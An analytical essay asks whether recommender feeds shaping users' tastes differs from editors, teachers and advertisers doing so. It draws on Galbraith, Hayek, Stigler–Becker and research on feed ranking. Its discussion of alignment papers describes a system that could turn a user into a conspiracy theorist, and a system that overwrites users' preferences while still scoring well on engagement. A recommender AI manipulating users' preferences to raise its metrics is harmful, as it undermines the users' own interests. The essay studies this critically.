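# Does All Curation Shape Preferences, and Does That Make Recommender Influence Unremarkable?

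## What a feed selects and what it can change in a person

Curation means selecting and ordering what other people will see. Newspaper editors, radio programmers, museum staff and teachers who draw up reading lists all do it. Since the late 1990s, when Amazon began suggesting products to its customers, software has taken over a growing share of the work. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user from a larger stock, usually by predicting how the user will react. These systems now fill the opening screens of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Netflix and Spotify.

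Many people worry that recommender systems change what their users like. A common reply is that editors, broadcasters, advertisers and teachers have always done this, so software that does it raises no special problem. Judging that reply requires knowing roughly how a feed works and what "changing what people like" means, because the phrase covers at least five different things.

### From a stock of items to an order

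A feed is the list of posts, videos or songs that a user scrolls through, and most large platforms build it in roughly the same way. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the process at one of China's largest short-video apps. When someone opens the app, software narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores each one for that person, and sends the ten or twenty with the highest scores to the phone. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. X's 2025 code works on a smaller scale, gathering about 1,700 posts and discarding any older than 48 hours before scoring the rest (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*).

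The score is based on predicted reactions. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research center at Columbia University, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that platforms essentially predict a user's reaction from how similar users reacted to similar posts. They judge similarity mostly by past behavior. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos, and two people count as similar if they reacted to many of the same ones. The individual predictions are weak. At the time of the essay, users of most platforms engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and TikTok's users with a little over 5%. But across millions of people, the predictions are good enough to find items that will do well with a large audience or a particular niche.

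Several predictions then have to become one number. X (2026) gives its rule in the notes to its published code:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

P(action) is the predicted probability that this user will take a given action, such as liking the post, replying to it, reposting it or lingering on it. X predicts fifteen actions in all, and gives negative weights to blocking the author and reporting the post. Bekavac and Mayer report that all thirty weights in the 2025 code default to zero. X sets the working values outside the released code, so outsiders can see which reactions it predicts but not how much weight it gives each one.

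Those weights can determine which video a viewer sees first. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified set: 1 for a like, 3 for a comment, 10 for a share and 4 for expected viewing time, with a deduction of 10 for clickbait and smaller ones for low-quality news and fake accounts. In an invented example, a lesson on chopping onions has a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a comment and 2% of a share, 0.5 minutes of expected viewing, and a 5% chance of being clickbait. It scores 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.20 + 2.00 − 0.50 = 1.83. A kitchen prank has chances of 5%, 4% and 2%, 0.7 minutes of expected viewing, and a 20% chance of being clickbait. It scores 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.20 + 2.80 − 2.00 = 1.17, so the lesson ranks first. Without the clickbait deduction, the same viewer would see the prank first, because the lesson would score 2.33 and the prank 3.17.

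After the scoring, a last pass usually spreads out posts by the same author and mixes in advertisements.

### Why operators want to rank by preference

Most terms in such a score predict engagement, meaning recorded behavior such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Operators rely on engagement because they can record it immediately for every item, whereas nobody has a good way to trace how a single post affects whether a user will still be around next year. A preference, by contrast, is a person's disposition to value some items over others, which other people can only infer from what the person chooses or says.

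Companies have commercial reasons to learn what users prefer as well as what they click on. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that models trained only on likes and watch time tend to favor videos with short-term appeal over videos that match the interests that bring people back. The company began asking randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video they had just seen matched their interests. Its older rules for identifying a true interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, the new ranking raised total engagement by 5.2% and improved retention.

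Users themselves notice that their stated preferences differ from their behavior. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers had screened out the four volunteers who showed no gap, so the study describes the gap but can't show how common it is. Stated interests and behavior seemed to match more closely in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news app. The category people clicked most was among their declared interests in about 77% of cases, though the declarations missed much of the variety in their other clicks.

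Ranking by preference makes sense as an aim only if the preference exists independently of the ranking. A little notation shows why. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u, and an item as another list, x. The value of the item to the person comes from multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

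value = u · x

The value grows as much when the person comes to fit the item as when the system finds an item that fits the person better. Standard engagement measures do not distinguish these cases, and Carroll and colleagues observe that a system that completely overwrote its users' preferences would still score well as long as the users stayed engaged. Meta's survey has the same limit, since a viewer would answer "5" whether she had loved cooking for twenty years or had picked up the interest from the feed last month. An operator who cites well-matched users as proof of good service is therefore assuming that their preferences did not come from the ranking. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith raised this problem about advertised goods in 1958.

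### Five changes that share a name

Suppose Ruth opens a video app in January and it shows her a few cooking videos. By June she watches cooking videos every night. People would say the app had shaped her preferences, and they could mean any of the following.

The least dramatic possibility is that Ruth liked cooking all along. She grew up around a busy kitchen and still cooks on Sundays, but the app had been sending her football. In that case, when she lingered on a few cooking posts, the app raised its predictions of how she would react to cooking and showed her more of it, without changing her preference.

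Ruth may instead have learned that something existed. She enjoys slow work with her hands but had never heard that people keep a sourdough starter alive in a jar for years. Recommender systems are well suited to informing people in this way because they don't need a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of news, which readers cannot search for until they know that something has happened. The video gave Ruth's existing liking for slow handiwork another outlet.

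A changed belief is a different case. Ruth may have known about home cooking for decades but thought it expensive and difficult, until thirty videos of dinners made in twenty minutes changed her mind. She still wants good, cheap food and has only revised her view of how to get it. Her new belief may be false, since the videos leave out the washing-up, and if a friend talks her out of it, her wish to cook should fade too.

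A person can form a habit of watching a feed without coming to care about what it shows. Suppose Ruth opens an app in bed out of habit and watches a stranger glaze a ham. She would have watched anything else in that slot, and if the app disappeared for two weeks, she would not look for ham videos elsewhere. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define preference broadly enough to include habits, as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking. That definition suits their aim of connecting research from several disciplines, but it is too broad for a dispute about what feeds do to people, because it puts someone who habitually scrolls past glazed hams in the same class as someone who cares about cooking.

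Finally, Ruth may come to value cooking. She gives up her Saturday mornings to go to the market, she minds when a sauce splits, and she picks a cookery course over concert tickets, though a year ago, with the same facts, she would have picked the tickets. She would do all this even with no app on her phone. This is a preference shift in the strict sense, a change in the disposition itself rather than in what reaches her, what she knows or what she clicks out of habit. Brown would also ask whether Ruth is glad to have become a cook or wishes she had her Saturdays back, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that people have desires about their own desires.

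One of these changes can lead to another. Franklin and colleagues stress that behavior often comes before the preference and helps produce it. Ruth could drift into the bedtime habit, pick up some beliefs about twenty-minute dinners, try one, and find by June that she cares, without any single video having persuaded her. Platforms also deliberately show people some unfamiliar items to test their interest, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that this testing may give users new interests as well as reveal old ones.

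### Why a preference shift is hard to observe

Whichever of these things happened to Ruth, the app's records show only that she watched more cooking videos in June than in January. Even a single view is ambiguous. Brown describes a person who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds, and lists six possible explanations. The person may like such videos and want more. The video may have caught their eye even though they are indifferent to it or think it a waste of time. They may have been hate-watching, or their spouse may have started talking. Franklin and colleagues cite a more general formal result that an observer cannot infer both what someone prefers and how rationally they pursue it from behavior alone, without an additional assumption.

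In the spring of 2022, the Chinese app that Luo and colleagues studied ran a week-long campaign of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app boosted these videos for a random tenth of users, putting at most one boosted video in each person's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose instead of falling. It was 14.75% higher during the campaign and still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the boost ended.

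Had the celebrities changed what people liked? The researchers split viewing into two factors:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

If Ruth gets 40 cooking videos a week and plays 10, and later gets 80 and plays 20, she watches twice as many but still plays one in four. In the experiment, the mix of recommended videos shifted toward categories that usually appear alongside celebrity entertainment. The share of recommended videos that people played also rose, but it rose across most categories, with no detectable tilt toward the celebrity-related ones. If people had developed a new taste for celebrities, the share should have risen more in those categories. Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign had mainly given the system better information about tastes users already had, though they cannot rule out that it made people like the app more in general.

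That reading is sensible but indirect, because the share of videos played would go up if Ruth had come to love cooking or if the software had started picking bread videos for her instead of cakes.

The layout of a feed also makes it harder to infer what people like from what they click. People pay more attention to the top of the list, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of liking than a click on the ninth. How often an item appears can matter too. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) tests for this by varying how much exposure 25 items get, fitting the same model to each set of choices, and comparing the inferred preferences. Tastes are the same in both cases, so a large difference comes from the exposure.

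Asking people about their preferences avoids some of this, but answers shift with the wording of the question, people are not always candid, and a single survey cannot show change. The news-app audit had users' current interest profiles but no history of edits, so it could compare interests with clicks but could not show whether either had changed. To establish that Ruth values cooking more than she did, a researcher would have to question her more than once, starting before the videos arrived, and observe what she does away from the app, including after she has learned about the dishes. Carroll and colleagues used simulated users because they needed true preferences to test their method against, and real interactions never supply them.

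### Baselines

Suppose someone could measure how much Ruth values cooking on a scale of ten, and she scored 2 in January and 6 in June. The feed's share of that change depends on the baseline, the alternative it is compared with. Measured against her January score, the shift is 4 points, but some of it may have other causes, such as her move into her first apartment in March. If she would have reached 3 with a chronological feed, which lists the newest posts from the accounts she follows, the ranking accounts for 3 points. If she would have reached 5 with a feed of randomly chosen posts, the ranking accounts for 1.

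Carroll and colleagues use two of these baselines, the earlier preferences and the random feed, and call the change under the random feed a "natural" shift. They use the random feed as a rough substitute for having no recommender. Ideally, they would use a person who had access to everything and could take it all in, but nobody can collect data on such a person. Hundreds of random videos a day would also have effects of their own. Experiments on working platforms usually take the platform's ordinary ranking as the baseline. The 14.75% rise in late-night use, for instance, is the difference between that ranking with and without a boost, so it doesn't measure what either group would have watched, or come to like, without a ranked feed.

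## The argument that recommenders only do what editors and teachers always did

Suppose a researcher settled on a baseline and showed that the feed really had given Ruth a taste for cooking. Many people would shrug, because a newspaper's food column or an enthusiastic teacher could have done the same. Behind the shrug is an argument from precedent:

1. All curation shapes preferences.
2. Editors, broadcasters, advertisers and teachers have always shaped preferences this way, and they did not wrong people merely by doing so.
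3. Recommender influence is the same kind of thing.
4. So recommender influence needs no special concern.

The pattern is older than the software. The economist Friedrich Hayek used a version of it in 1961 against Galbraith's complaint about advertising.

The word "special" matters in the conclusion because editors and advertisers sometimes do harm, so likening feeds to them can't show that feeds are harmless. The argument is strongest as a demand for consistency. If a feed talks Ruth into a dangerous diet with false claims, a magazine that printed the same claims would have wronged her in the same way, and the ordinary objection to lying covers both. Anyone who thinks the feed's influence is worse than the magazine's has to name a difference between them and explain why it matters. Critics usually name the feed's scale, its personalization, its training on users' own reactions or the lack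 of an accountable editor. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in general. Deepfakes make blackmail more convincing, for example, but deceiving people to coerce them is an old wrong, and nobody finds it ethically puzzling.

In this form, the argument requires only that curators often shape preferences and that people generally put up with it. Not all curation has to shape preferences. A playlist that someone hears once in a taxi, for example, probably doesn't change her tastes.

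### Whether media change preferences at all

Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, defended something close to the opening premise in a 2021 forum thread, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* The user who started the thread, zdgroff (2021), asked what supported the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that algorithms built to maximize clicks learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Gooen's claim did not depend on algorithms learning to do this. He wrote that media sources naturally change people's preferences, so algorithms that direct people to media sources will also change those preferences.

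Suppose 2% of the people who become regular viewers of a political channel convert to its cause. If a recommender brings the channel 10,000 regular viewers who would never have found it otherwise, it produces about 200 converts, even though the software itself has no persuasive power. If those viewers would have found the channel anyway, the recommender produces no converts.

zdgroff had two doubts. Media might only be giving people information or misinformation, which would leave their preferences as they were. And news channels probably work through long exposure, which a recommender could bring about only by suggesting similar videos again and again, or by suggesting one that led to many more. Gooen replied that the line between information and preference is thin, and asked on which side of it a disagreement about abortion would fall. He also pointed out that people spend a lot of time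 on YouTube and keep getting recommendations from the same clusters of videos.

He makes the stronger case about exposure, given how many short videos a typical user watches in a day. His answer about information is weaker, because a correction should undo a changed belief but not a changed value, even if the two are hard to tell apart in a particular voter.

Gooen argued that feeds resemble older media, not that they are harmless. His evidence included articles about families who felt that Fox News had transformed a relative. He also said that any such claim would need evidence about the size of the effect.

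Technology companies often deny that their feeds shape anyone. In a memo reported by Social Media Today, the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth wrote that the company's algorithms were "primarily exposing the desires of humanity itself". YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, told a California jury in February 2026 that its recommendation algorithm is "just asking you what you like to watch", according to the Oman Observer's *YouTube argues it isn't social media in trial* (2026). If that is true, the companies have no influence to excuse by comparing themselves to editors and teachers. A company that denies shaping its users also can't consistently claim that every medium shapes its audience.

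### Three versions of the argument

People who appeal to precedent have at least three different claims in mind, and each would prove something different.

Some people who make this argument mean that no feed could be neutral. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, made a related point in his essay *You and the Algorithm* (2021, reprinted by SmartCompany). He asked where anyone would start if Netflix listed its thousands of films and shows alphabetically. An alphabetical list would also steer viewers toward titles beginning with A. *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues, 2022) calls curation "a historical constant", because people have always found films, books and music through somebody's selection.

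If this version of the argument is sound, a feed's influence on people isn't a sufficient objection to it, because any replacement would influence them too. But the argument doesn't help us choose between feeds. In the invented example of the onion lesson and the kitchen prank, a deduction for clickbait determines which video the viewer sees first. Either order influences her, but one may treat her worse than the other. Defenders of nudges (small changes in how options are presented that steer people's choices) have relied on a similar argument that influence is inevitable.

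Others mean that society accepted the older influence. Clegg wrote that people's response to sensational content "isn't new", as generations of newspaper subeditors could attest. Newswav's *YouTube argues it is not social media in landmark addiction trial* reported that Li compared YouTube with Netflix and traditional television. The plaintiff in that case, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, and the jury found that negligence by YouTube and Meta was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Huamani (2026) reported in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* that both companies appealed in July.

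The day after the verdict, Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026) argued in *#Addiction*, a column for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, that social media companies are "far from unique" in making things people want to use or in failing to prevent overuse. She wrote that the same legal theory could reach food companies, streaming services and television networks. If the comparison holds, a society that lets television networks do their best to keep viewers watching can't consistently penalize a social media company merely for trying to do the same, though this leaves open whether it should let the networks do so.

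A third group means that recommenders influence people no more than editors and teachers did. The philosopher Dan Williams comes closest to this in *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, which argues against blaming social media for political hostility and distrust in the United States. He says polarization began rising decades before Facebook. In 1987, the Reagan administration ended the fairness doctrine, which had required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in an unbiased way. Rush Limbaugh's conservative radio show went national the following year, and Fox News and MSNBC followed in the 1990s. Fox News is still the most widely used news source among Republicans and Republican-leaning independents, 57% of whom say they regularly get news from it. Clegg's essay also cites a Harvard study that traced disinformation about the 2020 election mainly to political elites and mass media, with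 social media in a secondary role.

Measurements could refute this version more directly than the others, and Williams supports it partly with large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Even if it is right, it shows only that the size of a feed's effect is no reason to worry about it more than about cable news, and both effects could be bad. Williams writes that the platforms "are not harmless" and may speed up worrying trends. His subject is also political attitudes, so his evidence has little bearing on whether a feed can give someone a taste for cooking or a kind of music.

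### Whether people really accepted the older curators

People fought for decades over several of the older curators, which weakens the premise that those curators wronged nobody. In 1978, the US Federal Trade Commission considered banning television advertising to children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell them something. Congress blocked the plan two years later. Quebec banned most advertising to children under 13 in 1980. In 1974, parents in Kanawha County, West Virginia, kept thousands of children home from school because they thought new textbooks would turn the children against their religion and their country.

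A defender can point to the word "merely" in the premise. The West Virginia parents wanted different textbooks, and presumably few of them thought that a school wrongs children merely by choosing what they read. This answer is fair for schools but works less well for advertising to young children. Critics of that advertising objected to the influence itself, arguing that a four-year-old cannot recognize a sales pitch and so cannot resist it. At most, then, the precedent shows that influence was acceptable under certain conditions, such as the audience being old enough to understand what the curator was trying to do.

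Another answer is that the older fights were panics. The psychologist Amy Orben gives the fullest account of this pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. The director of a child study association complained that "no locks will keep this intruder out". In 1941, the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and movie crime dramas. Many parents today would be happy for their children to listen to radio plays. Comic books and television later caused similar alarm, as novels had in the 18th century.

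Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology worries the public, politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they have made much progress, a newer technology arrives and the cycle begins again.

The history gives a good reason to discount alarm as evidence. In terms of probability:

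odds of harm after alarm = odds of harm before × P(alarm | harmful) / P(alarm | harmless)

If 90% of harmful media and 90% of harmless media cause alarm, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and alarm doesn't change the odds that a medium is harmful. A parent's fear of TikTok would then be no better a guide to harm than a 1930s parent's fear of radio.

The same reasoning applies to calm, though, so here the panic thesis stops helping the defender. Orben observes that evidence did not resolve the earlier worries and that society moved on to a new technology. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that personal experience with a technology reduces the belief that it corrupts the young. If people relax about whatever they grew up with, harmful or not, then we can learn little about what radio did to its listeners from the fact that nobody now fears it. In the case of comics, the panic also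 led to restrictive legislation, so later parents may have been calm partly because the comics had changed.

### From "not wrong in itself" to "unremarkable"

If all three premises are true, a recommender system does not wrong people merely by shaping their preferences. But it does not follow that its influence needs no special concern. A teacher who chooses novels for her class does nothing wrong by shaping her pupils' taste. If she assigned only novels by her husband, though, parents would have a complaint, and pointing out that teachers have always chosen the books would not answer it.

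In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people's appetite for sensational and provocative posts was not new, and that cable news and tabloids had relied on it for years. But he added that at scale this appetite can undermine public discourse and lead to polarization.

A defender who only wants consistency will reply that parents already know how to object to the teacher with the novelist husband, and that users can object to a bad feed in the same terms. That reply works only if recommender influence is "the same kind of thing" in a demanding sense. A feed must select and order items as an editor does, and it must also have whatever made the editor's influence tolerable, or something just as good.

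Clegg's essay makes that harder to show. Although he cited newspaper subeditors when discussing sensational content, he also wrote that Facebook differs from older media because no editor dictates a front page for millions of readers. He compared the user and the algorithm to a couple making dinner, where one buys the ingredients and the other decides what to cook. The comparison suited a feed mainly of posts from friends and pages that the user had chosen to follow. It suits a short-video app less well, because the software also chooses most of the accounts whose videos the user sees.

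American courts face a legal version of the same question. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated compiling and curating other people's speech as expressive activity that the First Amendment can protect. It left open whether this applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behavior, with no independent standards for content. In a brief for a later case, the privacy group EPIC (2026) argues that feeds built on behavioral profiles fall outside protected editorial discretion because users' behavior, rather than a post's message, determines the selection. A ruling would settle whether the law treats such feeds like newspapers, but not whether they affect people in the same way.

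Some evidence also suggests that recommenders leave out part of what older curators did. Ferraro and colleagues studied how far a recommender gives a whole population a shared familiarity with certain kinds of film, as a public broadcaster might try to do. They chose categories that recommenders tend to neglect, including films by women and films from outside the West. Their measure, commonality, estimates the probability that every user will become familiar with a given category. They used it to compare about twenty algorithms on a million film ratings. Algorithms that ranked higher on a standard measure of how well recommendations fit individual users tended to rank lower on commonality, with a correlation of −0.45 between the two rankings (on a scale from −1 to 1). Ferraro and colleagues accept that curation has always existed, but they still think recommenders need new standards, which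 they take from public broadcasting.

So a precedent can be used to judge recommenders as well as to excuse them, and it can also be used to criticize the older practice. If feeds and older curators are alike in every way that matters, then either both kinds of influence are acceptable or neither is, and the likeness alone doesn't show which. Nolan Brown expects readers to find it absurd that food companies might be the next defendants, but someone who already thinks snack makers should answer for products designed to be hard to stop eating will read her list as good suggestions. Similarly, Williams mentions the tobacco industry's propaganda and the suppression of reporting on lynching to show that America's problems with truth are old, but both examples also count seriously against the people who decided what the public would see.

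The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote comes close to this reversal in *Towards a Critical Social Epistemology of Social Media*. He objects to "exceptionalism", the habit of treating social media as uniquely good or bad for what people know. He thinks philosophers too often pick one good feature of an established institution, show that social media lacks it, and ignore the institution's faults. He agrees with defenders of feeds that no system for spreading knowledge is neutral, but he concludes that old and new systems should face the same tests, including what they do for individual users and whether they treat people fairly as sources of knowledge.

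How well a defender can resist the reversal depends on which older curator serves as the precedent. Few people would accept that every literature teacher does wrong, so a defender who cites teachers can say that the reversal must contain a mistake. That reply is weaker if the precedent is advertising to four-year-olds, which many people would condemn. Even a defender who cites teachers has to explain what makes their influence acceptable. It might be that teachers answer to parents or aim at the pupil's own good, but neither is obviously true of a feed that an operator tunes for watch time.

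## Galbraith and Hayek on wants created by those who supply them

Hayek, too, used literature teachers as an example when he answered Galbraith in 1961. The two economists were arguing about advertised goods, but feeds also raise the question of whether satisfying a want still counts in a supplier's favor if the supplier helped create it.

### Galbraith's argument

Economists in the 1950s usually took people's wants as given and asked only how to satisfy them. On that view, a rich country has good reason to keep producing more, because its people never run out of wants. Galbraith (1958), in *Consumer Behavior and the Dependence Effect*, a selection from his book *The Affluent Society*, objected to the starting point. His argument runs roughly as follows:

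1. The case for producing more consumer goods rests on the urgency of the wants they satisfy.
2. In a rich society, production itself creates many of those wants.
3. Nobody can defend a process by pointing to wants that the same process created.
4. So satisfying those wants does not justify the extra production.

He called the second premise the dependence effect, meaning that wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them. Sometimes this happens passively, as when a man sees his neighbor's new car and wants one. Producers also create wants actively, by advertising. Advertising spending reached about $10 billion in 1956, though Galbraith granted that not all of it went toward creating wants.

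Galbraith asked readers to imagine a man attacked every morning by demons that fill him with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. If the demons come on their own, he has good reason to look for shirts and squash. If he bred the demons himself, and satisfying the passions they cause makes them work harder, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons.

Galbraith made two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a contrived want can't be urgent. A hungry man doesn't need an advertisement to tell him about food, so a breakfast cereal that sells only after an expensive campaign can't matter much to the people who buy it. The second is that a society might be justified in satisfying wants that have what he called "bizarre, frivolous, or even immoral origins", but not wants produced by the process of satisfying them.

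His best example supports only the second claim. In it, a kind man collects money for hospital beds and fails to notice that the town doctor is knocking people over with his car to keep the beds full. A pedestrian with a broken leg needs a bed urgently, no matter who broke the leg. The fundraiser's mistake is to infer from the full beds that there is a shortage.

### What Hayek's reply settles

Hayek, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), accepted that society creates most wants and denied that anything follows about their importance:

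1. People are probably born wanting little more than food, shelter and sex.
2. They learn nearly everything else they want from other people.
3. If a want were unimportant because someone had learned it, literature, music and painting would be unimportant.
4. They are important, so a want can be learned and still matter.

Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and Hayek said his own taste for Jane Austen was not "original with myself". Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and he asked whether a pupil's love of poetry is worthless because it came from her teachers.

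This refutes the claim about urgency. It also gives defenders of recommender systems a sound argument, because nobody can dismiss Ruth's love of cooking just because she got it from an app.

The claim about justification survives Hayek's example, which persuades because most readers already think literature is worth having, for reasons that don't depend on how many pupils come to like it. A man who learns to crave slot machines from a casino has also learned a want from its supplier, but his craving gives the town no reason to license a second casino. Hayek showed that a learned want can be valuable, but it takes a further reason to show that a particular one is.

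How much this matters depends on how one counts. Suppose a woman has 10 wants and can satisfy 8 of them. Advertisers give her 5 more, and she earns enough to satisfy 4 of those. She now satisfies 12 wants instead of 8, which looks like progress, but she also has 3 unsatisfied wants instead of 2. The share she satisfies is still 80%, which fits Galbraith's cautious conclusion that welfare at the higher level of production "may be the same".

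In *The Dependence Effect, Consumption and Happiness*, Dutt (2008) defended Galbraith against the objection that people may gain from consuming more even if someone else created their wants. He drew on research into income and happiness, which is the right kind of evidence because it doesn't assume that people benefit from whatever they buy. He also answered the complaint, close to Hayek's other argument, that firms can't create wants without the consumer's consent.

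### Many producers, one ranking

Hayek thought Galbraith's wording suggested, without quite stating, that producers determine what consumers want. He wrote that all producers try to do this, but how far any one of them succeeds depends on what the others do and on many other influences. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". This part of his reply therefore depends on no single producer in a market having that power, which might not be true of feeds.

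A feed has many competing producers. Two cooks with rival sourdough videos are in much the same position as two makers of breakfast cereal. But a single ranking system determines which of them Ruth sees and in what order, and their rivalry does not limit the system's influence when it puts cooking ahead of football. Only alternatives to the ranking, such as another app, a friend or library books, can limit that influence.

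Hayek's point has a formal counterpart. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure a firm's ability to steer people by asking how much it could change their behavior if it chose the most effective action open to it:

power = largest average change in behavior that any available action would cause

If the most effective change to a ranking would shift viewers' weekly watching of political videos by 30 minutes on average, the operator's power over that viewing is 30 minutes. Hardt and colleagues studied this power in a simplified model in which people change their behavior to get a better result from a firm's predictions. They found that a monopoly can have a great deal of this power, and the most when it can treat each person differently. Competition and outside options reduce it, and two firms can be enough to bring it to zero if their services are perfect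 substitutes.

That proviso matters for feeds because an app with four years of Ruth's reactions and an app she installed this morning are not perfect substitutes. The new app therefore restrains the old one less than a rival cereal restrains a cereal maker. But the model and the evidence on ranking both deal with behavior. *Performative Prediction* (2023) cites online experiments in which consistently moving a search result down distorted the traffic at the first position by as much as 66%. Clicks can change that much without any change in what people like.

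Taken literally, Hayek's claim also holds for feeds. No ranking system determines what Ruth likes, because her neighbors and her childhood in a busy kitchen influence her too. But a system can fall short of determining someone's tastes and still be much more than one weak influence among thousands. A system that orders most of what a person watches falls somewhere between those extremes, and how strong its influence is depends partly on how few such systems there are.

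Hayek also argued that even if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, the "much more powerful example of his fellows" would soon offset it. This is in tension with his previous sentence, in which consumers already swayed by producers influence the rest. If the app has also given Ruth's friends a taste for cooking, their example will push her further towards cooking. And if she sees other people mainly through the feed, the ranking selects whose example reaches her. Hayek's argument works best when the people around her don't use the app, or when it recommends them something else.

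### Two feeds that each produce a satisfied user

An operator who defends a ranking by citing preferences that the ranking helped form reasons like the hospital fundraiser. A worked example shows how this reasoning fails even when the users are sincere and the survey is conducted honestly.

Suppose that in January Ruth values cooking and football equally, at 3 on a scale of ten. Feed A would show her eight cooking videos and two football videos an hour, and Feed B would do the opposite. Six months of Feed A would raise her liking for cooking to 6 and leave football at 3. Six months of Feed B would raise football to 6 and leave cooking at 3. Multiplying the number of videos of each kind by how much she values that kind gives an hourly value for each feed:

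| Whose preferences | Value of Feed A | Value of Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth in January | 24 + 6 = 30 | 6 + 24 = 30 |
| Ruth after six months of A | 48 + 6 = 54 | 12 + 24 = 36 |
| Ruth after six months of B | 24 + 12 = 36 | 6 + 48 = 54 |

She ends up preferring whichever feed she gets by 54 to 36, and its operator could truthfully report that she would hate to switch. Her satisfaction is real, but no one can use it to decide which feed to build, because she would be just as satisfied with the other one.

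Comparing the final scores doesn't help either, since both are 54. If her liking for football rose to 9 instead, Feed B would score higher, at 78, but that would show only that this liking was easier to inflate.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In their example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants it never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer, but as a believer he would want it always to show them. If each recommendation is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the first scores -100 and each later one scores 100, so the total after three is 100.

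An obvious remedy is to judge everything by the preferences a person starts with, but this produces a tie in Ruth's case and might rule out teaching poetry to Hayek's pupils. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it will keep recommending conspiracy theories to him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for a system that can change the people it serves. Each objective either rewarded some influence that looks objectionable or was so restrictive that the system would often do nothing.

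They also point out that the influence in Bob's case can be made to seem welcome by changing the story and keeping the numbers the same. That is a good reason to think the answer has to come from outside the numbers. For example, conspiracy theories are mostly false, while cooking might save Ruth money, or she might have asked the app to help her learn it.

A defender can fairly say that a literature teacher who cites only her grateful pupils is making the same circular argument. So is a newspaper that cites only its loyal readers, and so is any curator whose only evidence is the approval of people whose tastes the curator helped to form. Teachers usually have other evidence, such as pupils who can now follow a difficult book. An operator could look for similar evidence, but watch time and satisfaction scores don't provide it.

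### If tastes never change

The case of the two feeds assumes that Ruth's tastes changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists can do without that assumption. They treated tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. In their account, a person's tastes stay the same while the amount she gets out of the things she buys and does changes.

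On their account, people don't ultimately want concert tickets or flour. They want more basic things, which they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill. The example is music:

music appreciation = f(time spent listening, musical skill)

Listening builds skill, and skill makes each later hour more rewarding. If an hour of listening gives a beginner 2 units of appreciation and gives the same person 6 units a few years later, each unit now takes her 10 minutes instead of 30. She listens more because appreciation takes less time, even though her taste for it hasn't changed.

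Stigler and Becker explained advertising in a similar way, directly opposing Galbraith. Suppose a woman wants to look younger and believes that a $12 jar of cream will give her 2 units of youth. An advertisement convinces her that it will give her 4. She now expects to pay $3 per unit instead of $6, so she buys the cream, though her wish to look younger hasn't changed. They allowed that her new belief could be wrong.

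The theory explains Ruth's preference shift as a gain in skill or a change of belief. She always wanted, say, absorbing work and good dinners, and the app made cooking an easier way to get them. This would solve the puzzle of the two feeds, since we could judge both outcomes by one fixed set of tastes. But to use the theory, an operator would need to know her underlying tastes, which a record of what she watched doesn't reveal.

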